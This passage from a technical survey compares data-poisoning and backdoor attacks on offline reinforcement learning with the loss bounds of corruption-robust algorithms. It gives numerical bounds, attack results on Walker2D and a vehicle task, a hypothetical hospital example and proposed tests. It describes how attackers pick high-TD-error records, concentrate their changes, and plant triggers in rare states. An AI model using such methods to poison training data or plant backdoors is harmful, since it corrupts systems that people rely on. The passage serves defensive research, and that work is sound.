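The backdoor experiments on offline reinforcement learning described earlier state their budgets as shares, 5 or 10 percent, so they cannot establish whether the share or the number of altered records matters. A test could train the same algorithm on datasets of different sizes from the same environment, for example 10,000, 100,000, one million and ten million records. For each size, researchers would find the smallest number of altered records that achieves a fixed aim, using several random seeds. If they plotted this number against dataset size on logarithmic axes, a slope near 1 would mean that attackers need a constant share of the records, and a slope near 0 would mean that they need a constant number.

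The test should include at least two attack aims, switching the policy to a worse action already in the log and planting a backdoor. If true evidence is what matters, the slope should be near 1 for the switch and near 0 for the backdoor. The test should also vary how often the targeted action appears in the log, separately from the log's total size. If the required number changed with the log's total size even when the number of records of that action stayed constant, the explanation would be wrong.

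The effect of the attacker's choice of target should be tested separately. An attacker who must promote one particular treatment faces more contrary evidence as the log grows. But real logs often have a long tail, in which new rare situations keep appearing as data are added. An attacker who will accept any harmful decision can therefore always pick a situation with only a few records, and might need no more alterations for a log of ten million records than for one of ten thousand.

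## Whether the guarantees hold at the budgets attackers use

Even if a defender knows the corruption share exactly, a guarantee is useful only if its bound on the loss is below the largest return the task allows, since no policy can lose more than that. For most of the algorithms described so far, the bound is that low only when the corruption share is much smaller than the shares attackers use in published experiments.

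### The bounds in numbers

Take a task with H = 10 steps, d = 10 features and rewards between 0 and 1, so the largest possible return is 10. Let the relative condition number κ be 2. With negligible reward noise and an unlimited log, the bound that Zhang and colleagues prove for robust regression under partial coverage is

(H² + H²√d) · √(dκε)

apart from constants and logarithms. At ε = 0.001 this is 416 · 0.141, or about 59, although a policy that earned nothing would lose only 10. The bound drops below 10 only if ε is less than about 3 records in 100,000.

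Shorter parameter vectors would remove the √d inside the bracket and reduce the figure to 28, which is still too high. The constants in Zhang and colleagues' proof raise it from 59 to about 460, excluding one that depends on the regression routine. Under full coverage their bound is H³ε/ξ, which is 10 at ε = 0.001 even with the best possible coverage, ξ = 0.1. They note that this bound is vacuous unless ε is at most ξ, but in a ten-step task ε has to be below ξ/H², or 0.001.

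The uncertainty weights that Ye and colleagues introduced in 2023 give a better guarantee, at least on a well-explored log. Their analysis scales an episode's total reward to at most 1, and the corruption term in their bound, dζ/n, becomes dHε if each altered record can add as much as 1 to ζ. With d = H = 10, that term is 0.1 at ε = 0.001 and 5 at ε = 0.05. It is ten times smaller if the attacker can change only rewards, because each change then adds at most 1/H to ζ. The bound also has a sampling term of order Hd^(3/2)/√n, which stays above 1 until the log has about 100,000 episodes.

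The sparse method of Tran and colleagues has a bound of order H³√(κsε), where ε is the share of trajectories that are corrupted. Even if only one feature matters (s = 1), the bound is about 45 at ε = 0.001. With their fast regression routine, it is about 250 at the same ε and drops below 10 only when ε is under 3 in a billion.

The table below gives all of these as percentages of the largest possible return, without sampling terms or constants. The full-coverage rows assume the best possible coverage, and the last row is the lower bound dHε, which applies to every algorithm.

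| Guarantee | ε = 0.1% | ε = 5% | Informative below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust regression, partial coverage | 590% | 4,200% | 0.003% |
| Robust regression, full coverage | 100% | 5,000% | 0.1% |
| Sparse actor-critic, slow routine, s = 1 | 450% | 3,200% | 0.005% |
| Uncertainty weights, full coverage | 10% | 500% | 1% |
| Uncertainty weights, only rewards altered | 1% | 50% | 10% |
| Loss that no algorithm can avoid | 1% | 50% | 10% |

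So an attack on 5 or 10 percent of the records can succeed without contradicting any of these theorems. The one informative entry at 5 percent covers only altered rewards, whereas the backdoor attacks described earlier also change states and actions. It also assumes only ten features, while the state and action of the simulated Walker2D robot together consist of 23 numbers. Even if a linear function of those 23 numbers could describe the robot's values, which is unlikely for a walking robot, the lower bound at 5 percent would exceed the entire return. The algorithms attacked in these experiments were also ordinary ones without any such guarantee.

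### Many small changes or a few large ones

The vehicle attack by Ma and colleagues makes small changes to the rewards but may alter every one of them. It changes the 400 recorded rewards by 0.73 in the 2-norm, so the absolute changes sum to at most √400 × 0.73 = 14.6, or an average of at most 0.037 per record. If the attack alters every reward, then ε = 1 and only the guarantee in terms of ζ could apply.

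That doesn't mean it would protect the vehicle. A discount factor of 0.9 gives an effective horizon of about ten steps, so we can treat the log as 40 episodes of ten steps. The recorded rewards average 5.2 in size, so scaling an episode's total to 1 means dividing by at least 52, which leaves a ζ of at most 0.28. A general quadratic function of the four state and two control variables has 28 coefficients. With d = 28 and the best possible coverage, the corruption term is about 0.2, which would be a useful limit, but the sampling term is about 230 because 40 episodes are far too few. The theorem also requires bounded rewards, and the vehicle's quadratic costs have no upper limit.

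The sparse version of the attack alters only 2.5 percent of the rewards, and both kinds of budget can describe it. At that share, however, the partial-coverage bound in the ten-step task is about 290 on a scale of 10.

Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compare many small changes with a few large ones more directly. Their attacker measures each record's temporal-difference (TD) error δ_i, which is the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation for that record. If e_i is the size of the change to record i, the attacker solves

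maximise Σ |δ_i| e_i subject to Σ e_i² ≤ B

The solution makes each change proportional to the record's TD error. In tests on Walker2D, the budgets are pairs of numbers that appear to be the share of records altered and the size of each change. Their product stays at about 0.005. These are CQL's returns, averaged over five runs, where the return on clean data is 3,718:

| Share, size | Random noise | Computed changes, random records | High TD errors, equal sizes | Sizes proportional to TD error |
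|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 0.5 | 3,152 | 2,129 | 929 | 681 |
| 2%, 0.25 | 3,084 | 2,331 | 1,417 | 795 |
| 5%, 0.1 | 3,619 | 3,528 | 2,626 | 2,188 |
| 10%, 0.05 | 3,595 | 3,412 | 2,987 | 2,693 |

CQL loses 82 percent of its return when the attacker alters 1 percent of the records, but only 28 percent when the attacker alters 10 percent. The share of records altered therefore ranks the two attacks in the wrong order, while the total change is the same for both. The sum of squares, which the formal problem limits, ranks them correctly because it is ten times larger for the concentrated attack. By that measure, however, the more harmful attack also has the larger budget, so the comparison does not show that concentrating the changes is more efficient. IQL was much harder to damage than CQL and lost only 33 percent under the most concentrated attack.

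The attack may also be much weaker than the worst case. Qiu and colleagues start from a formula for a record's influence that contains an inverse Hessian, the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. They drop it because it takes too much computation for a neural network. In linear regression, that matrix is the same Λ that makes the penalty large for scarce actions, so without it the attacker's calculation no longer accounts for coverage. In the click example, every record of ad A has a TD error of 0.5, while B's non-clicks have 0.55. The rule would therefore select B's non-clicks first, even though altering one record of A moves that ad's average 50 times as far.

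Zhao and colleagues also choose records by TD error in their backdoor attack, and they tested how much the choice matters when they poison 5 percent of the records. On Walker2D, with a trigger at every tenth step, CQL's return was 452 when they poisoned the 5 percent with the highest TD error and 1,580 when they poisoned the next 5 percent. On Hopper, with a trigger at every twentieth step, poisoning the second group did more damage, with a return of 810 compared with 1,377 for the first. TD error seems to be a useful but unreliable guide to influential records.

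The next table compares the attacks with the guarantees. The attacks' effects come from the original experiments on ordinary learners. The bounds are for the much simpler ten-step task and are again given as percentages of its largest return.

| Attack | Share altered | Effect | Robust regression, partial coverage | Uncertainty weights | Unavoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten vehicle rewards | 2.5% | New destination | 2,900% | 25% (rewards only) | 25% |
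| Concentrated changes, Qiu and colleagues | 1% | CQL loses 82% | 1,900% | 100% | 10% |
| Removing rare behaviour, Zhou and colleagues | 1% | Average loss of 83% | 1,900% | 100% | 10% |
| Backdoor, Zhao and colleagues | 5% | CQL loses 87% with frequent triggers | 4,200% | 500% | 50% |
| Backdoor, *BAFFLE* | 10% | 47% to 65% lost after 20-step triggers | 5,900% | 1,000% | 100% |

The entries for uncertainty weights assume that each altered record does the most damage possible, which may be too pessimistic for small changes. The attack by Zhou and colleagues changes states and actions by at most 5 percent. If each change also shifted the Bellman gap by at most 0.05, ζ would be twenty times smaller and the bound would be 5 percent instead of 100. Whether the shift stays that small depends on how sharply values change between neighbouring states, and they change very sharply when a robot is about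 to fall.

### Average loss and rare states

All these percentages refer to an average. Zhang and colleagues define suboptimality as the expected loss over the usual distribution of starting states, so a failure in a rare state counts only in proportion to how often that state occurs.

In a hypothetical hospital, 99 percent of patients have a common condition and 1 percent have a rare one. For each condition, one of two treatments always works (reward 1) and the other never does (reward 0). The log contains 100,000 patients, and those with each condition were split evenly between the treatments, so the rare condition has 500 records per treatment. Among these records, an attacker changes 251 successes of the right treatment to failures and 250 failures of the wrong one to successes. The recorded success rates become 49.8 percent for the right treatment and 50 percent for the wrong one, so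 the learner gives every patient with the rare condition the treatment that never works. Its suboptimality is 0.01 · 1 = 0.01.

The attacker changed 0.5 percent of the log. A learner given this figure can subtract a margin for 501 altered records. The margin is 0.01 for the common condition but slightly more than 1 for the rare one. It is the same for both treatments, so subtracting it can't correct the choice between them. The guarantee still holds because it limits the average loss to twice the average margin, or 0.04. An administrator who saw only that number might reasonably approve the policy.

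If returns lie between 0 and 1, a bound of L on the average loss allows complete failure in starting states whose total probability is L. To ensure that patients who make up one in 10,000 lose at most a tenth of their return, the bound would have to be 0.00001. In the ten-step task, uncertainty weights could guarantee this only if fewer than one record in ten million were corrupted. For robust regression under partial coverage, the limit is about 3 records in a quadrillion, because its bound shrinks only with the square root of the corrupted share.

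Ye and colleagues use a stricter definition that bounds the loss from any given starting state. In the hospital, the rarest combination of condition and treatment makes up 0.5 percent of the log, so their corruption term is 501/(100,000 · 0.005), or just over 1. The bound therefore correctly reflects the possibility of complete failure but does not rule it out. Their definition still averages over what happens after the start, so a rare complication on day three counts only in proportion to its probability.

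A backdoor is the extreme case. The clean log does not cover situations with the trigger, so no bound of this kind applies to a policy that starts in one. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on Walker2D, IQL's score fell from 1,429 without the trigger to 141 with it at every tenth step, and BCQ's fell from 2,035 to 372.

### Assumptions that would narrow the gap

Better coverage of rare situations makes them harder to attack. If the hospital oversampled the rare condition until it made up half the log, each treatment would have 25,000 records there, and the attacker would need about 25,000 changes instead of 501. But better coverage alone does not make the published bounds informative at high budgets. With ε = 0.05 and a single feature, which allows perfect coverage, Zhang and colleagues' full-coverage bound for ten steps is still 50, on a scale that only goes up to 10.

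Another option is to limit corruption in each region of the data, as the work on exact policy recovery does. The lower bound relies on an attacker who uses the whole budget on the rarest state–action pair. If the attacker can alter at most a share ε of every pair's records, the margin is Hε everywhere and the number of pairs no longer matters. The loss over the whole episode is then at most 2H²ε, ignoring sampling error. In the ten-step task, this bound is 2 out of 10 at ε = 0.01, but it reaches 10 at ε = 0.05, which again guarantees nothing. In the one-step hospital example, a 5 percent limit would let the attacker alter 25 of the 500 records for each treatment of the rare condition. The right treatment would then have a lower bound of 0.90 and the wrong one 0, so the learner would choose correctly.

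Such a limit has to come from how the data are collected. If 50 clinics contribute equally to every combination of condition and treatment, and an attacker controls one clinic, at most 2 percent of the records in each region are false. If one clinic specialises in the rare condition and supplies most of the records for it, the limit fails where the hospital needs it. The limit also fails for a backdoor, because the attacker has written all the records that contain the trigger.

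Trusted records can replace the suspect ones in a few important situations. If the right treatment is better by Δ, a cautious learner needs about 7.4/Δ² trusted records of each treatment to identify it with 95 percent intervals. That is 8 records per treatment for the hospital's rare condition, where Δ is 1, and 740 if Δ is 0.1. For a thousand rare conditions with two treatments each and a Δ of 0.1, the hospital would need about 1.5 million trusted records. This approach suits a short list of situations the hospital already knows to be critical, but it does not help with a trigger the hospital has not thought of.

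### A test where the bounds mean something

No one has yet tested an adaptive attack on a learner with a proven guarantee, at a budget where the guarantee is informative. The experiments in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* come close, comparing an agent trained to withstand poisoned rewards with algorithms designed for contaminated rewards, including a corruption-robust bandit method and natural policy gradient. However, the poisoning happens while the agents act, so these experiments do not test learning from an altered log. Ye and colleagues tested offline learning, but they used a neural-network approximation of their algorithm, to which their theorem does not strictly apply. Zhang and colleagues used a simulation to calculate how far an attacker could shift a regression estimate, but they did not train a policy.

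A suitable test would have to use a small problem. With two steps, four features and κ = 2, the partial-coverage bound for robust regression, without constants, is about 1.1 out of 2 at ε = 0.001. Once the constants stated in the proof are included, it is informative only when fewer than about 6 records in 100,000 are corrupted, or about 60 in a log of a million. With uncertainty weights, the corruption term would be 0.008 at ε = 0.001 on a well-explored log, and a million episodes would reduce the sampling term to about 0.016, again without constants.

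Sixty corrupted records are enough to mislead an ordinary cautious learner if the log contains a bad action with only 60 records. An attacker can turn all of them into successes, which gives that action a lower bound of 0.82 under the Hoeffding rule from the click example. The ordinary learner would then prefer it to a common action with a true mean of 0.55, whereas a robust learner should not.

The attacker should have a copy of each learner and should at least try to cause the largest average loss, to make the learner take the worst action in one chosen rare state, and to plant a backdoor. In an environment this small, researchers could compute every policy's return exactly, and each trial would take a fraction of a second instead of a full training run on a neural network, so they could search far more possible attacks than anyone has tried on the simulated robots. They should report the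 average loss, the loss from each starting state, and the return when the backdoor's trigger is present.

If the assumptions hold, the average loss cannot exceed the bound, so the test would measure how much of the permitted loss an attacker can cause. If the worst loss researchers find grows in proportion to ε rather than √ε, the square-root penalty is probably larger than necessary. Practical versions of these algorithms take shortcuts, such as reusing the same records at every step or replacing the robust regression routine with a faster heuristic. An average loss above the bound would show that one of those shortcuts had removed the protection.
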